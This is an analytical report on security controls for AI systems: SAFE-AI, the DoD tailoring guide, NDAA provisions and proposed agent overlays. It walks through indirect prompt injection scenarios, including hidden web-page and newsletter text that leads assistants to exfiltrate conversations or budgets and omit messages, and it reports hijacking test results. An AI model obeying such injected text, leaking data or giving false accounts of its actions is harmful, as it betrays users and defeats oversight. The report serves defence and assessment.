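Suppose an agency has a chat assistant that summarises web pages and can fetch information through a plugin. An attacker hides instructions in a page, and an employee asks the assistant to summarise it. Kressel and colleagues warn that such an attack can use the plugin to send the user's conversation to an outside website without the user noticing.

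The row for this threat lists six controls, all under the AI platform. The list of 100 controls shows which baselines each control belongs to, and the question sets show what an assessor should ask.

| Control | Lowest baseline | What the assessor asks about the platform |
|---|---|---|
| AC-6, least privilege | Moderate | What keeps the chat plugin away from sensitive information? |
| AU-6, audit record review | Low | What audit records does the chat plugin produce? |
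| CM-5, access restrictions for change | Low | How does the organisation authorise changes to the plugin? |
| SI-3, malicious code protection | Low | What scans for indirect prompt injections? |
| SI-4, system monitoring | Low | How does the system detect them? |
| SI-10, input validation | Moderate | What input checks prevent them, and how does the organisation update and review its prompt filters? |

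An organisation with the moderate baseline already has all six controls, so SAFE-AI adds no new requirement here. It instead directs the assessor to ask about prompt injection under controls whose text doesn't mention it.

SI-3, SI-4 and SI-10 depend largely on recognising the attack, which is difficult because an injected instruction may be an ordinary sentence with nothing for a scanner to match. Under residual risk, Kressel and colleagues acknowledge that prompts can come from any uncontrolled source and that a harmful one may not look malicious. AC-6 does not have this weakness, because even a successful injection cannot steal sensitive records through the plugin if the plugin cannot reach them.

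However, the row lists no controls under the environment, where the agency could block the connection, even though the warning is about data leaving for an outside website. SC-7, on protecting the system's boundary, would be an obvious choice, and SAFE-AI's own questions on it cover outgoing connections, but the threat table lists it only under data poisoning.

Most of the expected answers restate the question as a statement with a blank to fill in. For SI-10, the expected answer is that the platform contains "[input validation checks]" to prevent indirect prompt injections. An organisation could fill the blank with the name of almost any filter.

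### The 100 controls

The 100 controls consist of 89 base controls and 11 enhancements, from 16 of the catalogue's 20 families. Five families account for 62 of them, with 18 in system and communications protection, 17 in access control, and nine each in system acquisition, system integrity and supply chain risk management.

Kressel and colleagues mark 78 of the controls as in the moderate baseline, seven as only in the high baseline, and 15 as in none. The 15 include SI-20 on tainting, SR-4 on provenance and CM-14 on digitally signed components. NIST left most of the moderate baseline out of its outline because it assumed that organisations had already implemented it. SAFE-AI does not assume this, so its list is longer but safer for an organisation that has not implemented a baseline.

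The list is still not enough by itself because it includes some control enhancements without the base controls they extend. It has AC-2(12), on monitoring accounts for atypical use, but not AC-2, and SA-3(2), on using live data before a system enters service, but not SA-3.

NIST's outline has six worked entries from outside the moderate baseline, and none of them is among SAFE-AI's 100 controls. SAFE-AI includes AC-2(12), which NIST omitted. The two teams chose different additions even though they worked from the same catalogue and considered many of the same attacks. Neither explained its omissions, so a reader cannot tell which choice is better.

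The threat table is also uneven. Pillitteri and Vassilev suggested eleven controls against model poisoning, but SAFE-AI's row for that threat lists only SR-3, on supply chain processes. In the same row, SAFE-AI recommends access restrictions, continual testing and baselines for model performance, but lists no controls for them. Some of those controls are in the row on loss of models, where a reader looking up poisoning could easily miss them.

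### Models that have learned from sensitive data

Kressel and colleagues argue that the risk of a model leaking data it has read depends on whether the model changes. This argument applies well beyond their own list. Suppose a model runs on an agency's own computers and reads tax records. If the model does not change, reading the records cannot directly cause it to leak them later. If it does change, for instance because the agency fine-tunes it on the records, the agency must assume that the model now contains them. Someone might be able to extract them with well-chosen prompts, so the agency must protect the model as it would protect the records.

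SAFE-AI draws on the Bell–LaPadula model, a formal access control model in which sensitive information must not flow from a high-security environment to a lower-security one. Developers usually move software the other way, from a loosely protected development environment through testing to a well-protected production system. Therefore, a model that has learned from production data should not be returned to the developers for debugging unless their environment has equivalent protection.

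The rule is deliberately cautious. A model may have retained nothing recoverable from a particular record, but an agency would find it hard to prove that. Differential privacy, which NIST lists under SI-19(6), might justify a less strict rule, but SAFE-AI does not include SI-19.

A system can retain information even if its model doesn't change. The application may log the conversation, or an agent may write notes for its next session. Kressel and colleagues' assurance covers only the model, so the agency must separately check the files that the rest of the system keeps.

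The argument also affects the RMF's categorise step, which SAFE-AI describes as largely unchanged. In this step, an agency rates a system's impact based on the information it handles. If fine-tuning puts tax records into a model that had none, the model's confidentiality rating may have to rise, which could also raise the baseline for the whole system. SAFE-AI would be more consistent if it required the agency to repeat the categorise step after such training.

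### Residual risk and the assessor's questions

The residual-risk column describes the risk that remains after an organisation has implemented the controls, which a bare list of controls would leave out. Kressel and colleagues write that none of their mitigations can eliminate the risk from zero-day exploits, which use flaws the defenders do not yet know about. For attacks on the power supply, they expect little risk to remain if the organisation plans properly. An official deciding whether to authorise a system needs to know about such differences.

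SAFE-AI's table does not estimate likelihood or harm, and some of its text is too general to help. The remarks on direct and indirect prompt injection are almost identical. Both warn that prompts may come from any uncontrolled data source, which describes indirect injection but not a user typing into a chat window. Several rows repeat that access controls do not address insider threats and refer the reader to another row. The entry on evading a model mentions an "IRS gatekeeper", and another names a Google document-reading service, which suggests that parts of the table began as advice for the US tax agency. Other organisations would have to rewrite these entries.

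The interview questions are most useful where they give a general control a specific meaning for AI. For example, the question for SA-17, which covers developers' security architecture, is about who can access a model's weights. A few of the expected answers also set a standard. To detect poisoned data, the organisation should build a test set that people have checked, which an assessor can ask to see. It should then compare the model's results with the test set, and trace and report any deviation.

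Other questions don't address the control they are listed under. AC-7 limits failed log-on attempts, but its questions are about simultaneous sessions, idle users and deepfakes. CM-14 requires signature verification before components are installed, but its questions are about how the organisation installs patches and don't mention signatures. An organisation could answer both sets well without having implemented either control.

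Interviewing is also only one of the three assessment methods in SP 800-53A. An assessor could test the chat assistant by planting harmless instructions in a web page, asking the assistant to summarise the page and checking whether it obeys them. MITRE has since started work on tools for this. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes scenarios that emulate prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot, with code that lets the tester choose the model. Results from such tests would be better evidence for SI-10 than the name of a filter.

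### Agents and accidents

SAFE-AI addresses systems that act in its row on excessive agency, which warns against giving an AI component more tools, permissions or autonomy than it needs and recommends human approval for all actions. That may suit an assistant that sends two e-mails a day, but it would defeat the purpose of an agent that takes hundreds of small steps to complete a task. None of the controls in the row requires approval, and AC-3(2), which requires two people to approve an action, is not among SAFE-AI's 100 controls.

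The report's questions on AC-12 (session termination) are also dated. The assessor asks how the organisation ensures that AI processing stops when the user's session ends. Many agents are meant to keep working after the user logs off, so the organisation needs a different rule for when they must stop.

ATLAS gained most of its material on agents after SAFE-AI appeared. Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, worked with MITRE on the first 14 agent-focused techniques and sub-techniques. The September 2025 release included techniques for poisoning an agent's memory, changing its configuration and stealing data through its tools. By May 2026, according to Cunningham and Dotter, a joint project with industry had contributed more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies, and MITRE had moved to monthly releases. EC-Council, a training company, gives a later total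 of 170 techniques, which probably includes sub-techniques. Someone has to match each new technique to controls to keep SAFE-AI's mapping current.

MITRE has also studied incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can complete tasks without continuous human oversight. In *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, Sundar (2026) reported that the team mapped the incidents to ATLAS and looked for chokepoints, the techniques attackers rely on. Chokepoints could give SAFE-AI the priorities it lacks, since a control that blocks one may stop several different attacks.

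A newer version of ATLAS would not help with unintended harm, such as when an agent deletes the wrong folder while trying to follow its instructions, because there is no attacker to detect. Kressel and colleagues note that accidents can have similar consequences to attacks and that defenders should address them, but their scope is adversarial threats. Only a few rows, such as those on configuration errors and excessive agency, clearly apply to mistakes as well.

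Incident response is the most serious omission, because it matters whether or not there is an attacker. None of the 100 controls comes from the catalogue's incident response family. In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, CISA and the NSA published ten voluntary practices for incidents with rogue AI agents, ranging from preparation and detection to recovery and reporting (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*). SAFE-AI reprints a CISA list of controls for especially valuable systems that includes five incident response items, but it connects none of those items to its 40 threats. An organisation with the moderate baseline will already have a general incident-handling process under IR-4, but it would have to write its own questions about AI, such as who may shut an agent down and how to reverse what the agent has done.

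## The US Defense Department's tailoring guide

The US Defense Department had an overlay for AI nine months before SAFE-AI appeared. David McKeown, its chief information security officer at the time, told Federal News Network in July 2024 that the overlay covered the security of training data, inputs, outputs and the models themselves. Other overlays gave detailed instructions for compliance, but he called this one "a little bit more vague" and described it as a start. He also thought that many concerns about AI had nothing to do with cybersecurity and needed something broader, like NIST's AI RMF.

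That overlay was probably the first version of the Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025). The department dates the first version to 2 July 2024. Version 2 followed on 14 July 2025 and mainly added a set of controls for AI models. The guide is still vague about how to implement a control, but it is much more specific than NIST's outline or SAFE-AI about who decides whether an AI system may operate, and on what evidence.

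### CNSSI 1253 and the four stages

The Committee on National Security Systems' *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2022), known as CNSSI 1253, sets minimum standards for rating these systems and choosing their controls. It uses the SP 800-53 controls but not NIST's high water mark, so a system keeps separate ratings for confidentiality, integrity and availability, each with its own controls. A payroll system rated low for availability would therefore not get the availability controls meant for moderate systems.

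Since October 2023, the Defense Department has required all its organisations to use CNSSI 1253, whether or not they run national security systems. The same control set therefore applies to both a scheduling model at a military hospital and a model that analyses intelligence.

The department based the guide on MITRE's ATLAS, interviews with its own experts and its own analysis, which included earlier work on software security and on robotic process automation (software that carries out routine office tasks). The department doesn't explain how these sources led to any particular control, so readers can't tell whether a control addresses a known attack on AI or was carried over from the work on office automation.

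Appendix B lists threats and controls for four stages of an AI system's life. The department marks each control as relevant to the AI model, to the infrastructure layer (the computers, storage and networks that host the model), or to both.

| Stage | Threats | Controls and enhancements |
|---|---|---|
| Design and acquisition | One, a compromised supply chain | 15 |
| Development | Four, including model poisoning and improper configuration | About 200 |
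| Deployment and use | 23, including evasion, model extraction and denial of service | About 120 |
| Monitoring | Three, including floods of junk data | 5 |

The development list is so long partly because it includes all 33 enhancements of SA-8, on security engineering principles. The deployment list contains no audit controls, and it omits SI-7 (integrity checks) and CM-3 (control of changes), even though erosion of a model's integrity is one of the threats at that stage. A system's baseline would normally supply these controls. But the list repeats other baseline controls, such as AC-2 on account management, so a team that used it as a checklist could easily overlook logging. The deployment list does have nine entries on incident response, which SAFE-AI lacks.

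### Model poisoning, from threat to control

The development table describes three ways to poison a model. An attacker who gets into the training environment can add data to the original set, change the existing data or their labels, or tamper with the learning process. Poisoned data can also come from a supplier.

The department's mitigation for all four development threats is to secure the training environment through configuration control, identification requirements and cryptography, and to monitor training so that the model learns from the correct data.

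The guide lists the 200 controls for the whole stage in a separate table and doesn't link poisoning to any particular one. Elsewhere, the department names five controls for model development: SI-7, SA-11(1) on code analysis, SR-8 on agreements for suppliers to give notice of problems, AU-6 on reviewing logs, and SI-4 on monitoring. A team could use the wording of the mitigation to find more, such as SC-28(1), which would encrypt the stored training data, and CM-5(4), which would require two people to authorise a change. Applying CM-5(4) to the training set would prevent a dishonest employee from relabelling the data alone.

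SAFE-AI has the opposite problem, with only one control for model poisoning. A usable list would be somewhere in between and would also include SR-4, on provenance. The Defense Department lists SR-4 only under acquisition, even though it warns in the development table that poisoned data can come through the supply chain.

The department describes seven roles in model development but does not assign the controls to them. Data and system owners set access policies and grant permissions. Data scientists and engineers acquire and prepare the data. Cybersecurity teams implement the access controls and encryption that protect datasets from poisoning. For CM-5(4), the data owner would presumably name the people who can approve a change, and the cybersecurity team would set up the mechanism that enforces the approval requirement.

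### One authorisation for the platform and the model

A Defense Department system may not operate without an authorisation, which is a senior official's formal decision that the system's risk is acceptable. The decision covers everything inside the system's authorisation boundary, so the programme must first decide what that boundary includes.

A depot that repairs aircraft might use a model to forecast which spare parts it will need. The model runs on a cloud platform and reads repair records from a separate system. The platform is the infrastructure layer and needs an authorisation to operate (ATO). The model goes through a process called Assess Only and does not need its own ATO. In this process, the team tailors the controls, assesses the model against them and collects evidence, including the model's source and training background, scan and test results, and records of how the team manages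 changes. The team adds the evidence to the platform's authorisation package, which an assessor reviews before the authorising official makes a decision.

The repair records are outside the boundary, so the depot also needs an agreement with their owner that sets out how the two systems interact. According to the department, this helps keep network defenders from mistaking the AI system's activity for an attack. Without the agreement, they might suspect theft when a program copies thousands of records at night.

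Treating the model as a component makes it easier to replace. Adding a model to an approved system typically does not require a new authorisation, although the authorising official has the final say and the system should be reauthorised if its risk changes. Whether the risk has changed will sometimes be hard to judge. If the depot replaced its forecasting model with one that could also order the parts, the platform would be the same but a mistake would cost much more. The department also recommends that teams review an AI system's outputs, at least at every re-authorisation, to see whether its impact rating should change. SAFE-AI does not require this review.

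The model can inherit controls such as the log-in system and encrypted connections from the platform. The depot's data scientists still need to know about the platform's vulnerabilities, because these expose the model too.

The tables in Appendix B are a poor guide to which controls a model can inherit. For deployment, the department marks IA-5(1), on passwords, as relevant to the model but not to the infrastructure, although a model cannot manage passwords. It marks PE-10, on emergency power shutoff, as relevant to both. These entries make sense only if the model's team is meant to confirm that the platform provides the control. A separate mark for inherited controls would make that clear.

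### Reusing the evidence elsewhere

Suppose a naval shipyard wants to use the depot's model. Under the department's reciprocity policy, the shipyard can reuse the depot's evidence instead of repeating the same tests. The department requires its organisations to make security documentation available for this purpose. The shipyard's own authorising official must still judge whether the evidence fits the new use. If the shipyard uses the same cloud, the evidence about the platform may apply almost unchanged, but the model's test results may not, because accurate forecasts for aircraft parts are weak evidence that forecasts for ship engines will be accurate.

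The department's rules for cloud services limit reuse more clearly. The department accepts an authorisation from FedRAMP, the federal government's authorisation programme for cloud services, as sufficient for public information. A service that will hold controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not classified, must also implement defence-specific controls.

### Departing from a control

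Suppose a scan of the depot's platform finds a critical flaw in a machine learning library. SI-2, flaw remediation, requires the depot to install security updates within a set time. But the updated library makes the model's forecasts unreliable, and retraining the model will take three months.

The administrators first fix what they can. The data scientists then retest the model, because a security fix can affect how the model works. The depot documents the remaining deviation in its security plan. It might propose cutting the platform's outside connections until it can install the update.

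The authorising official then weighs the flaw against the test results and the importance of the forecasts. Defense Acquisition University's *Cybersecurity and Risk Management Framework* lists the possible decisions, which include an ATO, an ATO with conditions and a denial. If the official allows the depot to go ahead, the depot must record the flaw and its planned fix in a plan of action and milestones, and track the flaw until it is fixed. The entry must also explain why the official accepted the risk in the meantime.

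The department does not let organisations use tailoring to skip steps or accept unmanageable risks. If steps have been skipped or evidence is inadequate, a system can receive only a limited authorisation with conditions. An official may accept a system that nobody monitors, but must justify this in the plan and in a formal exception to policy.

This procedure makes a named official accountable for each gap, which neither NIST's outline nor SAFE-AI does by itself. However, the department acknowledges that it has no single answer to how much evidence is enough, so two officials could reach opposite decisions about the same model. This also weakens reciprocity, because the shipyard's official cannot assume that the depot's official applied the same standard.

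### What is mandatory

The guide adds no requirements. The department describes it as tailoring guidance and best practices, and organisations decide which of the listed controls are appropriate and feasible. But much of what the guide describes is mandatory under other policies. The Department of Defense's *Risk Management Framework for DoD Systems* (2022) is the binding instruction on authorisation, and other policies require the use of CNSSI 1253, continuous monitoring and a review of controls at least once a year.

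Existing policy requirements and optional controls are easy to confuse because the department uses "must" and "need to" throughout the guide. For poisoning, existing policy requires an organisation to secure its training environment, but choosing CM-5(4) from the table is optional unless the control is already in the system's baseline. The guide does not apply retroactively to systems already in operation, but the department expects organisations to use it in their annual reviews.

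The department has since issued binding rules on the related subject of AI-assisted software development. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that they took effect on 8 September 2026. A human must review and approve any AI-generated change to functions that are critical to security or safety. Projects must also record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software, and include this record in their evidence. These rules would apply if the depot used a coding assistant to repair its library.

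Version 2 of the guide appears to be the latest. The library of the Department of War CIO (the Trump administration's preferred name for the Defense Department) still listed the guide in July 2026, without a version number. The process around the guide is changing. In September 2025 the Department of War (2025) announced a new Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct and criticised the previous framework as too reliant on static checklists and manual processes. Shery Thomas, an IT officer at Navy Installations Command, told GovCIO Media & Research that the biggest hurdle was getting people to stop thinking in terms of a three-year approval.

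Continuous assessment would suit a model that the depot retrains every week, because a two-year-old approval is little evidence of what the model has learned since. Inheritance and reciprocity are among the new construct's ten principles, so those parts of the guide should remain useful. The long tables look more like the checklists that the department now wants to abandon.

### What Congress requires of contractors

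The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, contains two sections on AI security. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gave the department 180 days to adopt a policy for its own AI systems. The policy must address threats including prompt injection, model extraction and supply chain attacks. This would fill a gap in the guide, which mentions "injection attacks" but never prompt injection by name. The department also had to review its AI security practices and report to Congress by 31 August 2026.

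*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the department to write a security framework for the AI it acquires, then change its procurement rules so that contractors that develop, deploy, store or host this AI must follow it. The framework covers source code, model weights, training data and the software used to evaluate a system's trustworthiness. Its strictest requirements must provide protection similar to that of national security systems, with priority for the most capable AI.

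To limit the burden, Congress also requires the department to weigh the security benefits against any slowdown in AI development, and to fit the requirements to what each contractor does. A company that only hosts a model should therefore have fewer duties than one that trains it.

Section 1513 does not bind contractors until the department changes its procurement rules or takes similar action. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) notes that the act sets no deadline for the framework. The department only had to update Congress on its progress by 16 June 2026, and the act does not require it to publish that update.

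The department must, as far as feasible, draw on NIST's publications and extend its existing frameworks, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), its programme for checking contractors' cybersecurity. That programme is now in doubt. On 13 July 2026, the department suspended plans to require certification by outside assessors, according to Wakeman's *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review* (2026). Contractors had complained about the cost, especially to smaller companies. More than half of the about 1,100 responses to the department's request for comments supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026).

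Self-assessments and government-led evaluations continue in the meantime. If the department builds its AI framework on the current CMMC, many contractors will assess themselves. A company could then be the one to judge whether its own protection against model theft is as good as that of a national security system.

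## One agent: the office assistant and the coding assistant

An AI agent chooses its own next step, whereas the developers of a predictive model decide in advance what happens after it returns a score or forecast. The agent often has access to the same mailboxes, files and code as the people it works for. NIST has not yet released its agent overlay, IR 8605D, but its 2025 concept paper includes two uses of a single agent that show which controls need changing.

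NIST calls the office assistant an enterprise copilot. According to a summary by Abaya, of the IT company Pellera Technologies, it can access a user's e-mail, files, calendar, customer records and IT systems, and can create calendar events or submit IT requests. The coding assistant reads and edits the organisation's source code, writes and runs tests, browses internal and public web pages, submits pull requests (proposed changes for others to review) and helps with deployment.

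Conventional programs mostly follow steps that a developer wrote. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* that an agent instead receives a goal, picks its tools and chains actions based on what it finds. They work with Perplexity, which sells agents, and wrote the paper as a response to NIST. If nobody can list an agent's actions beforehand, four assumptions behind the SP 800-53 controls become doubtful: that a system can separate input from instructions, that a permitted action is legitimate, that a fixed configuration keeps behaviour fixed, and that a logged identity shows who made a decision.

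### Valid input can carry instructions (SI-10)

SI-10, the control on input checks, applies to whichever inputs an organisation lists. The catalogue's discussion covers character sets, length, numerical ranges and acceptable values. According to the catalogue, screening inputs stops an interpreter from treating their content as commands. This works for conventional software because commands have a grammar. For example, a web form can accept a date and reject everything else.

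An enhancement, SI-10(6), requires the organisation to prevent injections of untrusted data. One way is to use a parameterised interface, which sends the user's text separately from the database command so that the database doesn't treat the text as part of the command.

Language models have no such interface. Li and colleagues write that plain text acts as code in an agent, because it steers which tools the model calls, and some of that text does not exist until the agent is running. An e-mail with the sentence "please send Anna the contract before noon" may be a request the user wants the assistant to handle or an attack, and its format is valid either way. An organisation could satisfy SI-10 by checking that messages are well formed and attachments are not too large, but its assistant might still follow a hidden instruction.

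An overlay can fix part of this through the parameter. It should list as an input everything the model reads, including calendar invitations, tool results, web pages, code comments and the text of pull requests. It should also require the system to label each input with its source and keep the label as the text moves through the task. NIST staff propose something similar in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which is to track where prompts and data came from so that decisions about an agent's actions can take this into account.

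Filters that look for known attacks are still worth having, but the overlay should state that they do not satisfy SI-10(6). Otherwise, assessors will probably accept a filter as prevention.

### How often agents follow injected instructions

In January 2025, NIST published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, now maintained by its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It describes a test of agent hijacking, in which indirect prompt injection makes an agent carry out an attacker's task. The agent ran on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024 and at the time one of the models most resistant to hijacking. The testers used AgentDojo, an open-source framework from ETH Zurich that simulates office work, travel booking, Slack and banking. In each scenario, the agent encounters data containing an attack while working on a legitimate task. The hijack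 succeeds if the agent completes the attacker's task.

The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. The testers then worked with the UK AI Security Institute to write new attacks for this particular model, which they developed on a random subset of the office tasks. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time on office tasks they had held back, so it worked beyond the tasks used to develop it. The new attacks also did well in the other three settings.

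CAISI looked separately at five malicious tasks, ranging from sending a harmless e-mail to a stranger to running a malicious script. The average success rate rose from 57% on the first attempt to 80% after 25 attempts at each task. The tasks differed a lot, and running the script was among the worst because it often succeeded and had serious consequences. An assessor who sees only the average would miss these differences.

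Models have improved since then. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The 41 scenarios covered tool use, coding, and agents that operate a computer through its screen. About 3% of attempts succeeded, ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and every model failed at least once. The success rate stayed roughly constant throughout the competition, so participants did not seem to be running out of ideas.

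These percentages are not comparable with the 81%, because that figure is for one finished attack, while the competition's rates include all the participants' failed experiments. In most scenarios an attack also had to leave no sign in the agent's final reply, so a hijack the user might have noticed did not count. But participants could read the whole preceding conversation and knew exactly which action to cause, advantages that real attackers seldom have.

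Even a 0.5% success rate is high for an assistant that reads all incoming mail. If each attempt succeeded independently at that rate, an attacker would have a 50% chance of at least one success after about 140 messages.

The 13 models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates do not describe the newest ones. Their greater capability may not make them safer. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that resistance did not rise uniformly with capability, and that attacks that beat the more resistant models tended to work on less resistant ones, but not the reverse. An organisation testing its own agent should therefore start with attacks that have beaten a more resistant model.

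### The confused deputy (AC-3 and AC-6)

AC-3 requires a system to enforce approved authorisations, and AC-6 keeps those authorisations narrow. Neither control considers why a program is using its access.

The programmer Norm Hardy described the resulting problem in 1988. A compiler, which translates source code into a runnable program, had permission to write to a directory that also held a company's billing records. Users could choose a file for the compiler's debugging output. One user, who had no permission to change the billing file, entered its name, and the compiler overwrote it. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy because it has authority from one party and takes directions from another.

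An office assistant with its user's permissions is in the same position. Suppose an employee asks it to summarise the morning's e-mail. One message looks like a supplier's newsletter, but white text at the bottom tells the assistant to send the draft budget to an outside address and leave the newsletter out of the summary. The assistant finds the budget and sends it. The file server confirms that the employee's account may read the budget, and the mail server confirms that the account may send mail. If the newsletter's sender had tried to open the budget directly, AC-3 would have blocked the attempt.

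Something similar was possible in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a widely used product. PYMNTS mentions EchoLeak, a flaw found in 2025 through which Copilot could leak sensitive data.

Limiting the assistant to its user's access does not help. Enhancement AC-6(8) prevents software from running with higher privileges than the person who runs it, and the assistant in the example fully complies. Li and colleagues explain that this much access was tolerable for people because designers assumed that most users act in good faith, that audits and consequences deter many of the others, and that people work fairly slowly. A hijacked agent can do damage at machine speed, and the threat of losing a job does not deter it.

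An overlay should therefore require the assistant to have its own, narrower permissions, and should make some AC-3 decisions depend on the task and the source of the data. For example, the assistant might be allowed to send a file outside the organisation only if the user typed the recipient's address. If the address came from an incoming message, the system would refuse or ask the user.

Narrower permissions will not stop every attack. In one of the competition's scenarios, a fake marketing e-mail contained instructions for the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit it from the summary. Sorting mail is part of the assistant's job, so the organisation cannot remove its permission to do so without losing much of the assistant's benefit.

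### Limiting what injected text can cause

In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich described CaMeL, a system they built that checks where data comes from. They assumed that some injections would deceive a model, and designed CaMeL to restrict what can happen afterwards.

Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting. CaMeL handles the request in four steps:

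1. A first model reads only the user's request and writes a short program: open the meeting notes, extract Bob's address and the document's name, fetch the document, send it.
2. A second model reads the notes and extracts the two values. It has no access to tools.
3. A conventional interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against security policies written in code. A policy might allow the document to go only to people who already have access to it.

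Hidden text in the notes cannot add a step to the program, because the first model never reads the notes. It could still cause the second model to return an attacker's address instead of Bob's, so the system also needs the last two steps.

On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. That is a modest loss for a guarantee that does not depend on a model recognising an attack. The guarantee does depend on the quality of the policies, which somebody has to write and maintain. It also covers only actions and data flows, not the truth of what the assistant writes. In the deadline example, CaMeL could prevent the fake e-mail from adding a step that marks another message as read, but the e-mail's text might still cause the second model to leave the deadline out of the summary.

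CaMeL probably suits the office assistant better than the coding assistant. Someone who wants a document sent can usually describe the job in advance. A coding assistant looking for a bug has to run a test, read the error and decide what to try next, so a program written before the assistant has read anything would often be useless. Li and colleagues' layered approach is more practical for that kind of work. It combines defences in the model with sandboxes (isolated environments in which code can do little harm) and fixed rules for actions with serious consequences.

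The catalogue has controls that can express CaMeL's requirements. AC-4, which covers information flow, is in the moderate baseline. AC-4(1) bases flow decisions on attributes attached to the information, and AC-16 covers attaching those attributes. Neither AC-4(1) nor AC-16 is in any baseline, so an agent overlay would have to add both.

### The same configuration, different behaviour (CM-2)

For most software, the approved configuration that an organisation records under CM-2 gives a fairly good idea of how the system will behave. If two servers have the same program and settings, a test on one is good evidence about the other.

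An agent's behaviour can change while its approved configuration stays the same. Its output varies from run to run, which is why CAISI's repeated attacks succeeded more often than single ones. Its output also depends on what it reads, which for some agents includes notes they saved in earlier sessions. Li and colleagues warn that an incorrect fact in such notes can affect later decisions, even without an attacker. Models also use tool descriptions to decide which tool to call, so an outside supplier could change an agent's choices by rewording a description.

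NIST's outline for predictive AI applies CM-2 only to training and maintenance. For agents, the control should also apply during deployment, and the documented configuration should include the exact model version, the standing instructions, the list of tools with their descriptions, and any skills, which are packages of instructions or code that extend what an agent can do. Memory changes too often for anyone to approve each entry, so the organisation could instead record what wrote each entry and keep earlier versions so it can restore them.

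A list of components is still weak evidence of how the agent will behave, so the overlay should also require testing against a standard. The organisation could define a set of ordinary tasks and attacks, run each one several times, and repeat the tests whenever the model, instructions or tools change. CAISI's 25 attempts per attack would be a reasonable starting number. An assessor could then check whether the results fall within limits the organisation set beforehand. These tests would not cover everything the agent may encounter, but they would cover much more than a single successful run.

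The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) proposes a way to enforce the approved configuration. Each agent would receive a short-lived identity tied to a signature of its current code and model, and the system would check both before every critical operation. The check would fail if someone had replaced the model, but it would not detect an approved model that is following instructions in a malicious e-mail.

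### The name in the log (AU-10 and IA-9)

AU-10 requires irrefutable evidence that a person, or a process acting for them, performed actions that the organisation specifies, such as approving a payment. It is only in the high baseline. IA-9 requires services and applications to identify themselves before they communicate, and it is in none of the baselines. An organisation that relies on the moderate baseline therefore has neither control.

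If the office assistant uses the employee's password to send the budget, even a tamper-proof log will name the employee as the sender instead of the assistant. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post, says people commonly share their own credentials with agents. It also warns that agents running on a developer's computer under the developer's account can impersonate the developer and use all of the account's access.

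Under IA-9, an overlay should require every agent to have its own identity. That would separate the assistant's actions from the employee's but not show whether the employee, a model error or a newsletter caused an action. Enterprise Security Tech, reporting on guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its allies, describes compromised agents that approve payments or alter contracts while appearing legitimate in audit logs.

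For significant actions, the AU-10 record should therefore cover the agent, the person who delegated the task, the request and the outside material the agent had read by then. Software outside the model should write this record. The model's own explanation is poor evidence because a compromised model may generate a plausible but false explanation of its actions, as Dziemian and colleagues note.

Human approval shows who decided on an action only if the person was paying attention. NIST compares inattentive approval to attacks that send someone log-in prompts until they approve one to make the prompts stop. A user whose assistant asks for permission all day similarly learns to click "allow" without considering the action, and the log would still record a person's approval. As one remedy, NIST points to approved "flight plans", in which the user agrees to a set of actions in advance. An overlay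 could also reserve individual approval for actions that are hard to reverse, such as paying money or deleting records.

### NIST's work on identity and delegated authority

In their February 2026 paper, Booth and colleagues proposed a demonstration project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE). The project would cover agents inside an organisation but not those from untrusted outside sources. Its three possible uses are office work, software development and security operations. Booth and colleagues asked reviewers, among other things, how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions are not fully predictable, and how an agent can prove its authority to perform a particular action.

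The paper starts from standards that many organisations already use. SPIFFE gives a running program a cryptographic identity. OAuth lets a user delegate limited access without sharing a password. If an employee wants the assistant to arrange a meeting, an authorisation server can issue a token (a digital pass) that allows the assistant to read one calendar for an hour. The calendar service checks the token and refuses any request it doesn't cover. The organisation can revoke the assistant's access without locking the employee out.

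Anyone who steals an ordinary token can use it, and its permissions are often too broad. NIST's August post recommends Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, which ties a token to a secret key so that a stolen copy is useless without the key. To narrow permissions, it points to Rich Authorization Requests, which can describe a specific action instead of a general category. Another specification, Transaction Tokens, is meant to carry these limits along when one program calls another, so that authority narrows with each call.

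The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). CAISI had separately asked for advice on securing agents, and the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) found a consensus among respondents that SP 800-63, NIST's digital identity guidelines, is the right foundation but incomplete for agents.

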